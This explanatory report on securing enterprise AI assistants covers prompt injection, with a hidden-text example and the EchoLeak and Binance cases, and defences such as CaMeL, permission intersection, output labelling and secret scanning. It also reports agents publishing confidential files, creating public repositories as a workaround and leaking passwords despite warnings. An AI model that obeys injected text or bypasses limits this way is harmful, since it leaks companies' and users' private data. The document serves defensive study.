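1. A purchaser saves the list in a shared folder. The indexing program extracts all the text, including the white line, because it ignores colour.
2. A colleague asks the assistant what the new pump costs.
3. The search program finds the passage with the price, which also contains the white line. The colleague may read the file, so the permission check succeeds.
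4. The model receives the passage together with the question. In its training text, compliant replies often follow requests, so it may write: "The pump costs €340. Have a sunny day."

The greeting is harmless, but someone outside the company has changed what the assistant does. If the assistant could also send mail or delete files, a different instruction in the same place might cause damage.

Databases have a similar weakness, called SQL injection after SQL, the language in which programs send them commands. A careless website might build a command by joining "find the customer called" to whatever a visitor types. A visitor could then type further commands instead of a name, and the database would run them. Parameterised queries prevent this. The website's program sends the command with a blank in it:

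```
SELECT * FROM customers WHERE name = ?
```

The database interprets the command before it fills the blank with the name, then compares the name with the stored names. It cannot run the name as a command, whatever the visitor typed.

Language models may never get a fix equivalent to the one for SQL injection, according to *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post by David C that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre published in December 2025. He explains that a model only predicts the next token, so it has no built-in distinction between data and instructions that a fix could enforce.

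David C compares the model to a "confused deputy", an older term for a privileged program that someone with lower privileges tricks into acting for them. Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, for example by making it check whose request it is handling. He calls language models "inherently confusable" because no fix removes the weakness completely. Designers should therefore consider what an attacker could do with direct access to the model's tools. If the company could not tolerate those actions, a language model may be the wrong choice for that job.

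Every copy of an assistant has the same weaknesses, so a text with hidden instructions that works at one company may work at thousands. Employees also fall for fraudulent emails, and companies still give them access to files, but employees differ from one another, and a suspicious one may warn the others.

### Three conditions for data theft

The software developer Willison (2025) uses the name "lethal trifecta" for three conditions that together allow an attacker to steal data through a model:

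- **Access to private data.** The manufacturer's assistant can open the payroll files when a payroll clerk uses it.
- **Exposure to untrusted text.** It also reads supplier documents and incoming mail.
- **A channel out.** It can send mail, request a web page or put a link in its answer.

Removing any one of them prevents this kind of theft. For example, a program that summarises supplier mail but cannot open company files can leak only the mail. But an agent that can edit files could still damage them, even if it cannot send data out.

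Links are an easily overlooked way for data to get out. A web address can contain text, and the server at that address can record it, so an assistant without a mail tool may still be able to send data out.

Microsoft 365 Copilot met all three conditions in a flaw called EchoLeak, which the security company Aim Labs reported to Microsoft in January 2025. Reddy and Gujral write in *EchoLeak* that an outsider could have stolen data by sending a single email, without the recipient clicking on anything. The attack was possible because Copilot processed the outsider's text together with the user's private data and could send that data to an outside server. Microsoft had several protections in place, including a classifier that looked for injected instructions, but the attack got past them.

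Microsoft's advisory attributed the flaw, which had a severity score of 9.3 out of 10, to "AI command injection". The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* (2025) reports that Microsoft fixed it without customers having to act, and that there was no evidence of malicious use.

### The hijacked AI tool at Binance

Attackers can also misuse an AI tool without hiding any text. On 29 October 2026, thieves stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) summarises the company's incident report. In June an engineer downloaded a developer tool that the attackers had tampered with. Binance noticed and replaced the computer, but by then the attackers had learned who the engineer's colleagues were. In September the attackers sent one of these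 colleagues a fake job offer and a coding test that contained malware.

On 20 October the attackers used that second computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take control of two wallet developers' systems. Nine days later they used stolen credentials to run a malicious script against the service that approves withdrawals. In its *Security Incident Update*, issued within hours of the theft, Binance blamed an engineer's laptop and did not mention the AI tool. By 3 November, Binance and others had frozen or intercepted about $2.85 billion.

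Constantin does not describe the misuse of the tool as prompt injection. Someone who controls an employee's computer may be able to type requests into its tools, which would treat them as the employee's own. A model trained to ignore commands in documents would offer little protection against that.

Ori Segal, who runs a security company, argues in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* that the victim's AI was the only new element in the attack and that none of the other steps needed a model. Segal lists an over-broad deployment permission among those steps. Narrower rights for the AI tool would probably have made the attack harder, but the thieves also had stolen credentials and might have found another route.

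### Making the model resist

Defences against prompt injection either try to stop the model from following hidden instructions or limit the damage if it does.

Developers can train a model on documents that contain commands and reward it for continuing with the user's task. They can also mark outside text, for example with tags before and after it, to help the model identify the text's source. David C mentions that Microsoft found such marking makes attacks harder. A third method is a detector, a separate classifier that blocks incoming text that looks like an injected instruction. A list of forbidden phrases makes a poor detector because an attacker can reword the same request in many ways.

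The best argument for this approach is that the agent can still do any task. Training can also reduce harms that tool restrictions do not address, such as a false price in an answer. Newer models are also much harder to attack. Digital Applied (2026), a web agency's summary of the documentation for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, gives a success rate of 0.41 per cent for attacks in coding tasks, compared with 2.09 per cent for the earlier Claude Opus 4.8. These attacks were adaptive, meaning that the attacker adjusts them to the model. Anthropic also reported in June 2026 that Claude Mythos 5 had the best result so far on a prompt injection benchmark from the security company Gray Swan, but was roughly level with two earlier models on wider tests of attacks against agents.

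If the 0.41 per cent applied to hostile documents sent to the manufacturer, about four in 1,000 would work. But rates vary greatly with the task and the number of attempts. VentureBeat reports results for Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February 2026 that newer ones have since overtaken:

| Setting | Attempts | Attacks that succeeded without safeguards | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted coding environment | 200 | 0% | – |
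| Graphical interface | 1 | 17.8% | – |
| Graphical interface | up to 200 | 78.6% | 57.1% |

If attempts on the graphical interface had been independent, 24 would have been enough for a 99 per cent chance of success. The real figure was still below 80 per cent after 200, which suggests that almost every attempt failed in some test situations, while attacks succeeded quickly in others. A company therefore can't estimate its risk from the success rate of a single attempt alone. It also needs results for the kind of work its agent does. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 rarely failed when attacks came directly through the chat, but failed more often when they came through tools and outside content, as they would for the manufacturer's assistant.

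Detectors can look better in tests than they are. *AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark that adapts its attacks to the defence, tested the model DeepSeek-v4-Pro with a detector called PIGuard. A fixed set of attacks succeeded less than 10 per cent of the time without the detector and never with it. But adapted attacks succeeded against the detector 8.2 per cent of the time overall and 13.2 per cent in banking tasks. Both rates are higher than the fixed attacks' success rate without the detector.

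Even when nobody was attacking the model, the detector reduced the share of tasks it completed from 89.5 to 54.4 per cent, a drop of about two-fifths. A company that adopted PIGuard after testing it only with the fixed attacks would have lost this performance, and an adaptive attacker could still have got around the detector.

### Limiting what the model can do

The second approach assumes that some hidden instructions will work. Its main principle, set out by Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, is that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must be unable to trigger any harmful action. They doubt that general-purpose agents built on current language models can meet this standard, so they describe six designs for agents with narrower abilities.

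| Design | How it works | What an attacker may still achieve |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results | A user's own request can still lead to the wrong action from the list |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before it reads any outside text | False content in an email that the plan already includes |
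| Map-reduce | A separate model without tools reads each file and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | A wrong answer about the attacker's own file |
| Two models | One model uses tools but never reads outside text, and the other reads it but has no tools | A false value from the reading model |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a program that calls tools and uses models without tools to read text | False values in the program |
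| Context minimisation | The software deletes the user's prompt before the model writes its answer | A bad choice in the first step, such as the wrong search |

For example, an employee may ask an agent to find this month's invoices and email them to the accounts department. In a simple design, instructions hidden in a hostile file could make the agent collect other files and send them to the attacker. With map-reduce, a separate model reads each file and can output only whether it is an invoice. At worst, the hostile file is itself sent to accounts, which the attacker could also achieve by writing a real invoice.

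Such designs do not depend on recognising an attack, which is the strongest argument for them. An attacker may find new wording that a model follows, but it cannot add a tool call to a plan that is already fixed. The protection also remains when the company changes models, although an error in the surrounding software can break it, as happened with Copilot's rule for Confidential emails.

### CaMeL step by step

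CaMeL, a system that Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and the university ETH Zurich published in 2025, uses the "code, then execute" design. It adds a record of where each piece of data came from. Suppose a purchaser asks the assistant to send Anna the delivery date from the latest pump quotation. CaMeL would handle the request like this:

1. **Planning.** A planning model sees the request and a list of tools, but no documents. It writes a short program:

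```
quotation = files.latest("pump quotation")
date = reader("find the delivery date", quotation)
email.send("Anna", date)
```

2. **Running.** An ordinary program, called an interpreter, carries out the lines in order.
3. **Reading.** For the second line, the interpreter passes the quotation to a second model, which has no tools and returns a date. The planning model sees neither the quotation nor the date.
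4. **Tracking.** The interpreter records the origin of every value and who may read it. "Anna" comes from the purchaser, and the date comes from the supplier's quotation. A value calculated from several others keeps the restrictions of all of them.
5. **Checking.** Before each tool call, the interpreter compares these records with the company's policy. The policy might require that the employee chose the recipient, and that the recipient may read every source of the message. Anna may read quotations, so the interpreter sends the mail.
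6. **Refusing.** If a check fails, the interpreter stops or asks the purchaser to decide.

If the quotation contains a hidden request for the payroll file, nothing happens, because no line of the program opens that file and the reading model has no tools. If the purchaser had asked the assistant to email the contact named in the quotation, the policy would have blocked the email because the recipient came from the supplier's text. The supplier can still cause Anna to receive a false date, because the interpreter can reject anything that is not a date but cannot check whether a date is true.

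CaMeL cannot complete some tasks, such as "Read this customer's complaint and do whatever is needed", because it has to plan the steps in advance and the right steps depend on text that the planning model must not see. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 41 defences, found that most could not support tasks in which the actions depend on what the agent reads. Some defences handle such tasks only by asking a person. The survey also found that 33 of the 41 need extra computing power, and 18 of those rely heavily on a second language model. Someone at the company also has to write CaMeL's policies and keep them up to date, making them strict enough to stop data getting out without blocking legitimate work.

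The tasks that CaMeL gives up may also be the most dangerous. *AutoDojo* sorted its banking tasks by how much the user left to the agent. Against Gemini 2.5 Flash, an older model, run without a defence, attacks succeeded 66.7 per cent of the time when the user left the choice of action open and 13.9 per cent when the user specified everything. The groups were small, but the other test areas showed the same overall order. Even without CaMeL, the manufacturer can lower its risk by having staff ask for "the delivery date in this quotation" rather than "whatever needs doing about this quotation".

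### Permissions for the manufacturer's assistant

A company can also apply a simpler rule, which David C takes from an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes text from someone, its privileges drop to that person's. A company would not let a stranger use its payroll system, so an assistant that is reading a stranger's email should not be able to use it either. As a formula, the assistant's rights during a task are

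rights = *A* ∩ *U* ∩ *T*₁ ∩ *T*₂ ∩ …

*A* is a fixed maximum set of rights for the assistant, *U* is the set held by the employee who asks, and each *T* is the set held by someone who wrote a text that the assistant reads. The sign ∩ means that only rights found in every set remain. The table applies the rule to a purchaser's requests.

| What the assistant reads | Files it may open | What it may do |
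|---|---|---|
| Only the purchaser's request | Any file the purchaser may open, except those barred to the assistant | Answer, save drafts, send mail to colleagues, and send mail outside once the purchaser confirms it |
| A service report that any technician can edit | Files that both the purchaser and all technicians may open | Answer and save drafts |
| A supplier's price list | That list and the public catalogue | Answer in plain text without links |
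| A price list, for a comparison with secret target prices | The list only; ordinary software opens the target prices | Return each price as a number, which the software compares with the target |

In the last row, the assistant's input never contains the supplier's text and the target prices together. A reading model without tools extracts the prices, and the software rejects anything that is not a number. The supplier can cause a wrong number to appear, but could also do that by printing a wrong price. The purchaser still gets the comparison, but not an assistant that can discuss both documents freely.

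If the assistant opens the payroll file before a supplier's email, reducing its permissions when it opens the email does not remove the salaries from its input. The software should therefore start a new, empty session before the assistant reads outside text, and should not copy private text into that session.

Anyone who can edit a file counts as one of its authors, because they could have added a hidden instruction. Copied text is harder to handle. When a purchaser pastes part of a supplier's email into an internal report, the purchaser is the report's official author, but some of the text still comes from outside. A summary written by the assistant can also contain outside text. If the company treats the summary as its own document, a hidden instruction that survived in it could affect a later task with full rights. Summaries should therefore have the lowest rights of any of their sources,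 and staff should mark pasted outside text as external.

Asking people to confirm every action is a poor substitute for these limits. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded staff may approve unsafe actions. The manufacturer should ask for confirmation only before the assistant sends something outside the company or makes a change that is hard to undo. Ordinary software should show the actual recipient, the full text and any attachments, because hidden instructions that cause a wrong action could also make the model's summary of it wrong.

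The fixed maximum *A* matters most when someone takes over an employee's computer, as at Binance. The request then seems to come from the employee, so neither *U* nor the authors' rights restrict it properly. The assistant should therefore have no access to passwords, payment approvals or the tools that install software on company machines, even when the employee using it does. An engineer who needs these can log in to them separately, with a second proof of identity such as a hardware key that an attacker cannot operate remotely.

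## Labelling and checking what a model produces

A summary of the memo about Project Heron is a new text, so it lacks the memo's Confidential label. If a director pastes it into an empty document, that document gets the default label, Public, and can leave the company by email.

### Inheriting the highest label

The joint guidance from NSA recommends that, in general, AI output "should be classified at the same level as the input data", without separate guardrails for outputs. It gives no rule for inputs with different levels. The cautious reading is to take the highest:

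label(output) = max[label(*x*₁), label(*x*₂), …, label(*x*ₙ)]

Here *x*₁ to *x*ₙ are everything the model read before it wrote: the company's instructions, the question, the retrieved passages, tool results and the earlier conversation. Once the assistant has opened a payroll file, every later answer in that session is Confidential, even if it has nothing to do with payroll.

Some labels cannot be ranked by strictness. A payroll file restricted to HR staff and a drawing restricted to engineers may both be marked Confidential. Text that a model produces from both should be open only to people who are allowed to read both, which may mean only the directors or nobody.

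This rule is useful because ordinary software can apply it without understanding the text. Paraphrases, translations and tables all inherit the label, even when they barely resemble the source.

### Over-labelling and missing labels

Suppose each answer draws on ten documents picked at random from the manufacturer's archive, where 2 per cent are sensitive. The chance that none of the ten is sensitive is 0.98¹⁰, or about 82 per cent, so about 18 per cent of answers use at least one sensitive document.

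With BERT's error rates from the cables (87 per cent recall and an 8.1 per cent false positive rate), the classifier labels 9.6 per cent of the archive Confidential, mostly by mistake. About 64 per cent of answers (1 − 0.904¹⁰) then inherit the label.

The classifier also misses some sensitive documents, and those it misses make up 0.267 per cent of the archive. About 2.6 per cent of answers (1 − 0.99733¹⁰) draw on at least one of them. In more than half of these cases, another document the answer uses has the label, so the answer inherits it anyway. The remaining cases, 1.1 per cent of all answers, use a sensitive document but are labelled Public.

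| Documents per answer | Answers that use a sensitive document | Answers labelled Confidential | Answers that use a sensitive document but come out as Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6% | 26% | 0.7% |
| 10 | 18% | 64% | 1.1% |
| 30 | 45% | 95% | 0.4% |

An agent that reads 30 documents for a task would label nearly everything Confidential. Few secrets would go unlabelled, but staff would learn almost nothing from the label and would soon ignore it or work around it.

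Real searches return related documents rather than random ones. A question about pay might return ten payroll files, so sensitive documents probably turn up in fewer answers than the table suggests. False positives cluster too, and an engineer whose tutorials the classifier keeps flagging would see the label on almost every answer. If better source labelling cut the false positive rate to 2 per cent and recall stayed the same, 31 per cent of ten-document answers would inherit the label instead of 64 per cent.

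### Compilation and derivative classification

Label inheritance cannot deal with compilation, where harmless items together reveal something sensitive. Suppose an employee asks an AI assistant why the finance director travels so much. The assistant finds three train bookings to Leeds, an invoice from a law firm that specialises in takeovers, and a press article about a Leeds pump maker that needs a buyer. All of these are labelled Public, so the answer inherits that label even though it reveals Project Heron, the planned takeover.

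A curious colleague could always have pieced this information together from separate documents, but would have had to know where to look. The company can't label every combination in advance, because a million documents form about 500 billion pairs, so a person or an automated system has to check the text the model produces.

US rules for government secrets have dealt with both problems for decades. Executive Order 13526, on which they rest, lets officials classify a compilation of unclassified items if together they reveal a relationship that needs protection and that no single item reveals. For new texts based on classified ones, the rules require "derivative classification". eCFR's *§ 117.13 Classification*, from the online edition of US federal regulations, applies this to contractors. Anyone who paraphrases or restates classified information, or generates it "in new form", must mark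 the result consistently with the source. That person must also

- put their name and position on the document
- list the sources, if there are several
- adopt the longest period of protection among them
- whenever possible, move the classified part into an addendum if it is only a small portion of the document.

Training is compulsory at least every two years. The assistant could compile the list of sources, but the rule still requires an employee's name on the decision.

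Contractors may not make original classification decisions. If they develop information outside a classified contract and think it may need classification, they must protect it as if it were classified and ask the government agency concerned. The manufacturer could use the same procedure for compilation. An employee who notices that the facts in an answer together reveal a secret would label the answer Confidential at once and let the owner of the secret decide on the final label.

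The Department of Defense's *Derivative Classification*, a regulation since replaced, required staff to work out what a new text "contains or reveals". This test differs from inheritance. If someone read a secret file and then wrote about the weather, the highest-label rule would mark the text secret even though it contained nothing secret. The regulation also prohibited deciding from memory alone or from "general rules" about broad classes of information. A classifier that labels a document by its resemblance to past examples comes close to such a general rule, so the regulation would have allowed it at most as an aid to the person deciding.

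### Relabelling by content

The company could ignore the sources and run its classifier on each finished answer. The next table compares this with inheritance for 1,000 answers that each draw on ten documents. An answer counts as sensitive if any of its sources is sensitive. The calculation assumes that the classifier does as well on answers as BERT did on cables, and that its errors on answers and on sources are independent.

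| Rule for labelling an answer Confidential | Sensitive answers it misses | Harmless answers it labels |
|---|---|---|
| A source has the label | 11 | 465 |
| The classifier flags the answer | 24 | 66 |
| Either | 1 | 493 |
| Both | 34 | 37 |

Relabelling answers by their content removes most of the over-labelling but misses more than twice as many sensitive answers. It can sometimes detect compilation, where individually harmless sources combine into a sensitive answer. For example, a sentence about buying a pump maker looks sensitive whatever the labels on its sources.

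These assumptions make the combined rules look better than they are. A classifier that failed to flag the memo about Project Heron will probably fail to flag a summary of it too, so the "either" rule would miss more than one sensitive answer in 1,000. Summaries are also shorter than most documents, so the classifier has less text to work from. On the other hand, an answer that draws on a sensitive document doesn't always contain anything sensitive, and of the four rules, only relabelling by content could take full advantage of this.

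### Tracking the origin of each statement

A more precise method gives each statement in an answer the label of its source. If one sentence in a ten-sentence summary comes from a payroll file, only that sentence is labelled Confidential, and the reader can delete it before passing the summary on. The NSA recommends logging the path data follows through an AI system, which would supply the necessary records.

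Tracing a model's sentence to its sources is difficult. The model can cite a source for each sentence, but the citation may be wrong, and a document it read but did not cite may have shaped the wording. CaMeL's records are more reliable because ordinary software keeps them, but if a model reads ten documents together, any value it produces from them still carries all ten sets of restrictions.

The manufacturer can avoid this by having a separate model call read each document and return one statement, which software adds to a list. With BERT's error rates, about one statement in ten would have the label, compared with 64 per cent of whole answers. The method works for "what did each supplier quote?" but poorly for "why are our pumps failing?", which needs a model to read several reports at once. It also doesn't prevent compilation, since ten Public statements can still reveal a secret when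 combined.

### Human release and lower labels

A person who knows the business can judge content and context. At three minutes each, checking all 637 labelled answers in every 1,000 would take about 32 hours. Most answers don't need checking, because the employee who asked is already allowed to read the sources and can work with a label that is too high. If staff want to send 20 of the 1,000 outside the company, reviewing those takes one hour.

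Lowering an inherited label is defensible in three situations. The source's label may have been wrong, in which case the company should correct that label first so that later answers inherit the right one. The text may no longer contain the sensitive statement, as when someone removes the salaries from a staffing report. Or the information may no longer be secret, for example because the company has announced a planned purchase.

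In each case, someone responsible for the information should make the decision after seeing both the answer and the sources that gave it its label. This person should also consider what the remaining statements reveal together, and record the reason for the decision. Neither the model nor an employee who just wants to get an email through the DLP software should decide.

Under the stricter contractor rule in the eCFR, contractors may not downgrade material themselves, even when the date marked for automatic declassification has passed. Classified information that has leaked to the press stays classified until the government declassifies it. The rule also separates declassification from approval to publish. A company should do the same, because a price list that is no longer Confidential may still be unfit for its website.

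### Disclosure by agents without an attacker

A chatbot's answer stays in the chat window until someone shares it, but an agent may be able to publish its own work. Cyberhaven, which sells data security software, asked agents built on five models to prepare and publish a report on six months of product performance. The agents could use internal documents that included confidential board papers and customer data. Business Quarter's *AI agents disclose confidential corporate information* (2026) reports that the agents made confidential information public in 87 of 100 runs. Agents built on three open-weight models, which anyone can download, did so in 57 of 60 runs, and in 16 of those they exposed entire confidential files. Agents built on the other two models therefore disclosed something in 30 of 40 runs.

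The agents often recognised during the task that the material was confidential but published it anyway. If an agent asked for permission, the simulated user told it to use its own judgement, so the test doesn't measure how many disclosures a careful user would have prevented. But in 69 of the 87 disclosures the agent never raised the material with the user, so a user who refused every time it was raised could have prevented at most 18. In 54 cases the agent published before the user had replied at all.

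Cyberhaven benefits from alarming results, and the test covered one task in one simulated company, so 87 per cent is not a rate to expect elsewhere. But the disclosures are well supported, since human reviewers confirmed them in all 29 runs they checked.

The AI safety institutes of Singapore and South Korea, which do not sell such a product, also found frequent leaks. In *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Baek, Noh and colleagues (2026) tested three unnamed models on 12 routine office tasks. Between 15 and 58 per cent of runs were both fully correct and fully safe, depending on the model, the set of tasks and the institute running the test.

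One task was to move build settings from a private code repository to a public one, leaving out any passwords and server addresses. Two models met every criterion for doing the job correctly, but no model was fully safe in more than one in ten runs. An agent's success at its task therefore does not show that it handled the data properly.

Safety also varied with the task. One model was fully safe in 119 of 120 runs on the tasks Singapore designed, such as onboarding new staff and handling refunds. It was fully safe in only 60 of 106 runs on South Korea's tasks, several of which involved writing for the public or outside partners. The manufacturer should therefore test an agent on the kind of publishing it will do.

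AI agents can also include unsuitable information when they write for colleagues. In CI-Work, a benchmark of 125 simulated workplace tasks, agents had to find useful information and leave out related material that was unsuitable for the recipient. LeadDev reports that leading models included such material at rates of 16 to 51 per cent.

Agents have also leaked data in real use. In *PixelLeak* (September 2026), the security company Glow describes finding more than 13,000 internal images from over 300 organisations on public pages of GitHub, a site where developers store and review code. Developers had asked agents to attach screenshots of their changes for colleagues to review. People can attach images to a private review through a web browser, but the agents used a text-only interface that could not, so they put the images in public repositories and linked to them.

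When Glow reproduced the problem with Claude Code, the agent correctly reasoned that reviewers could not see images stored in the private repository. It then created a public repository without considering who else could see it. At one software company, more than a dozen agents adopted the workaround as a standard skill within a week and uploaded over a thousand screenshots and recordings of the company's product. At a manufacturer with over 100,000 employees, the images included a utility company's billing records.

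*'I leaked secrets'* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports a similar improvisation from November. During a routine code review, an AI coding assistant couldn't find its configuration file, so it read all the variables stored on the computer and leaked working passwords. Over ten sessions, it repeatedly read whole configuration files despite earlier warnings. In both cases, the agent worked around an obstacle in a way that exposed data. Instructions to be careful are weak protection against this, because nobody can list every workaround in advance.

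### Secret scanning

The checks before publication therefore belong in ordinary software that the agent cannot bypass. A secret scanner searches outgoing text for passwords and access keys. OECD's *AI Coding Assistants Drive Surge in Secret Leaks on GitHub* (2026) summarises a count by the security company GitGuardian, in which AI-assisted code changes leaked secrets at about twice the human rate in 2025. The tools may not account for the whole difference, because developers who use AI may also have different projects and habits. Scanning code alone is not enough, because about 28 per cent of incidents began in collaboration and productivity tools, such as Slack and Jira, according to GitGuardian findings reported by SecurityBrief US.

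Patterns find keys with a known format but miss a password like "Summer-Pump-9". Some scanners look for randomness instead, using the entropy of a string:

*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ

Here *p*ᵢ is the share of the string's characters that are character *i*. Entropy hardly helps with short strings, because "password" has 2.75 bits per character and a random string of eight different characters has 3. Long random keys stand out better, but so do harmless file hashes.

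Exact matching is more dependable. The company keeps its current passwords in a protected store, and the scanner compares keyed hashes of them with keyed hashes of the strings in the outgoing text. This finds "Summer-Pump-9" without giving the scanner a readable list of passwords. It misses passwords that are not in the store and any that the agent has encoded or split.

None of this works on screenshots unless the scanner first converts the image to text, and Glow warns that scanners usually don't. A scanner also can't recognise an unreleased product in a picture.

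### Destination rules

A destination rule can stop a screenshot that no scanner understands. Each destination has a highest permitted label, and the software allows a transfer only if

label(output) ≤ level(destination)

For the manufacturer, a "Public" label is not enough to justify publishing a document, because Public is the default. A document may have that label because someone approved it for release or because the classifier missed it. When an agent tries to send something outside the company, only approved documents should count as Public. Everything else that an agent makes from company data, including screenshots, should count as internal.

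| Destination | What the agent may send | Approval |
|---|---|---|
| Draft folder of the employee who asked | Anything the employee may read | None |
| Colleague's mailbox | Text whose sources the colleague may also read | None |
| Customer or supplier | Text approved for that recipient | The employee who asked |
| Company website or public code repository | Text and images approved for the public | A second person |
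| Anywhere else, including employees' private accounts | Nothing | Not available |

The last row matters most for the screenshots, because in 93 per cent of Glow's cases the images were in a repository under an employee's own username. The agent should have its own company account, without the right to create public pages or change who can see existing ones. The software should check who can read a destination each time it sends something, because a private repository may have become public since the last transfer. Developers also need an approved way to show screenshots to reviewers, or the next agent will look for another workaround.

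### Approval before publication

Cyberhaven's result shows why approval must not depend on the agent asking for it. The agent should only be able to create a draft, and a separate program should publish it:

1. The program freezes the draft and calculates its hash.
2. It runs the secret scanner and applies the destination rule.
3. It shows the reviewer the exact text and images, the destination, and the sources with their labels.
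4. If the reviewer approves, it recalculates the hash and publishes the draft only if nothing has changed.

The list of sources must come from the software's own log. An agent's account of what it used may leave out the board papers, and the reviewer would have no reason to look for them. The reviewer should also read the draft as an outsider would, because combining sources can reveal something more sensitive than their individual labels indicate.

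Saved approvals can leak secrets. InfoQ's *Claude Code Has Been Leaking Secrets through its "Don't Ask Again" Feature* (2026) describes how this coding agent saves permissions in a settings file to avoid asking for them again. The entries can include passwords, and some developers have published the file with their code. The security company Apiiro found 1,122 secrets in such files in public repositories, and 1,160 more in other places, such as shared settings, old versions of code and stored conversations with agents. The manufacturer's program should therefore record a hash of what the reviewer approved instead of the text itself, and each approval should be valid for one draft and one destination.

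## Detecting data theft, handling incidents and auditing the controls

An engineer with access to a manufacturer's whole design archive can copy another team's drawings without breaking any access rule. The manufacturer can still notice the theft if it logs who opens which files and compares each person's activity with their usual pattern.

### Modelling normal access

The simplest way to detect data theft is to count the files each person opens. If a payroll clerk opens 40 files on an average day, with a standard deviation of 10, a day with 90 files is five standard deviations above normal and is worth checking. Counting catches bulk copying but misses a thief who opens only one confidential memo.

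A trained model can also take account of timing. Beadles and Cain (2026), in *Signal Decomposition Reveals Structure in Insider Threat Detection under Sparse Temporal Data*, use an autoencoder, a network that compresses a record of someone's activity and then tries to rebuild it. The network has trained only on normal activity, so it rebuilds unusual activity badly. The size of its error gives the anomaly score:

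score = *α*₁ × error in when activity occurred + *α*₂ × error in how much there was

Short attacks mainly raised the first error, while longer ones also raised the second. The logs were synthetic, and Beadles and Cain don't treat such results as a forecast of how a detector would perform in a real company. They also chose the weights *α*₁ and *α*₂ using the test data, which makes the detector look better than it is.

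Google has used a detector that scores single accesses since 2018. Kantchelian, Neo and colleagues (2024), in *Facade*, describe how it works:

1. One network converts facts about an employee, such as role, team and meetings, into an embedding.
2. A second network does the same for a document, based on who has opened it before.
3. The anomaly score is one minus the similarity of the two embeddings, so an accountant who opens chip designs gets a high score.
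4. The software discards high scores that several people with similar colleagues share at the same time, because a joint project usually explains them.
5. It groups the remaining events by person over seven days and ranks the people for investigators.

Training requires no examples of theft. The program treats real accesses as normal and makes artificial anomalies by pairing employees with documents that other people opened.

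In a test, 15 Google employees posed as thieves and used their own access rights to look for sensitive data. In a workforce of over 100,000, investigators who checked ten people a day would have found three or four of the 15. That is a useful result for so little work, but the investigators would have missed most of the thieves.

Facade cannot detect someone who steals files related to their own work, and it does not cover AI agents or other non-human accounts. A patient thief could also try to make an unusual access look normal by repeating it. When Kantchelian and colleagues copied the simulated attack into the training data up to four times, Facade still ranked some attack events among the top 1 in 100,000, but with 256 copies it did worse than chance.

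Data thieves are rare, so detecting them poses the same base-rate problem as detecting rare sensitive documents. If one of the manufacturer's 2,000 employees is stealing data today, a detector with 80 per cent recall and a 1 per cent false positive rate has a precision of 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.01 × 1,999) = 3.8 per cent.

### Grouping signals into alerts

One odd event rarely justifies an investigation, so detection software adds up the evidence about each person or device. Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, updates a risk *r* whenever a new signal of weight *w* arrives:

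new *r* = 1 − (1 − *r*)(1 − *w*)

Suppose an engineer logs in from an unknown laptop (*w* = 0.5) and then creates a large archive file (*w* = 0.5). The risk rises to 0.5 and then to 0.75, which is above the alert level of 0.7. Signals from rules that trigger many times a day get a lower weight.

Risk also halves every six hours. If the engineer waits six hours before creating the archive, the risk falls to 0.25, and creating the archive raises it only to 0.625, so the software raises no alert. A slower decay would catch this engineer but would also combine more unrelated events into false alarms.

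A detection system can pass part of each signal's weight to linked accounts and devices, for example from a laptop to its owner. With at most ten false alarms a day, this raised recall from 62 to 81 per cent on attacks that crossed several systems.

Another way to reduce false alarms is to require more than one kind of evidence, such as an unusual login and an unusual download. In *A Hybrid Insider Threat Detection Framework*, Kausar, Muallem and colleagues (2026) tested this in a simulated company with eight malicious insiders. Confirmed false alarms fell from 33.7 to 0.2 per run, but confirmation took longer, which gives a thief more time.

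### Language models that triage alerts

Even grouped alerts can overwhelm a security team. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) cites a security centre that received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day, of which 0.01 per cent were true attacks. Another 49 per cent correctly matched activity that had a business reason. Companies therefore use language models to triage alerts, that is, to decide which to close and which to pass to an analyst.

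Canale tested alert triage in a simulated company with 200 people, 35 kinds of log and about 415,000 events a day. The 26 types of attack included stolen logins, rogue insiders and bulk copying of data. A language model that triaged alerts on its own closed 90 per cent of the false alarms but also dismissed 31 to 44 per cent of the attacks it was given.

Canale then limited which alerts the model, Gemini 4, could close. Ordinary software sent every alert with a risk of at least 0.9 straight to analysts, and the model could close the others only if its stated confidence was at least 0.9.

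| Set-up | Attacks found | False alarms a day |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed patterns, no triage | 73% | 4,640 |
| Complete system, first three simulations | 61% | 5.8 |
| Complete system, three new simulations | 57% | – |
| Complete system, attack types not used in tuning | 17% | – |

The limits worked as intended. In the first three simulations, 80 per cent of the detected attacks reached analysts regardless of the model's output, and the model closed none of the 25 that depended on its output. In the new simulations it closed four. The 17 per cent is more worrying, because a real thief may well use a method that nobody has tuned the system for.

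The detectors missed bulk copying from a single database until Canale added a baseline for each account, table and hour, which found 29 of 39 cases. The simulated company also had complete logs, which few real companies have. On a real log of logins, Canale's systems only once found the test attackers within the limit of ten false alarms.

*From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025, on 1,247 alerts from a recording of an attack. The model could search the logs, and 225 of the alerts belonged to the attack. It missed between 40 and 70 per cent of these 225 under five common ways of organising its work. In four of the five, it dismissed at least 88 per cent of the attack alerts for which its searches returned nothing, although an empty result may only mean that the search was too narrow.

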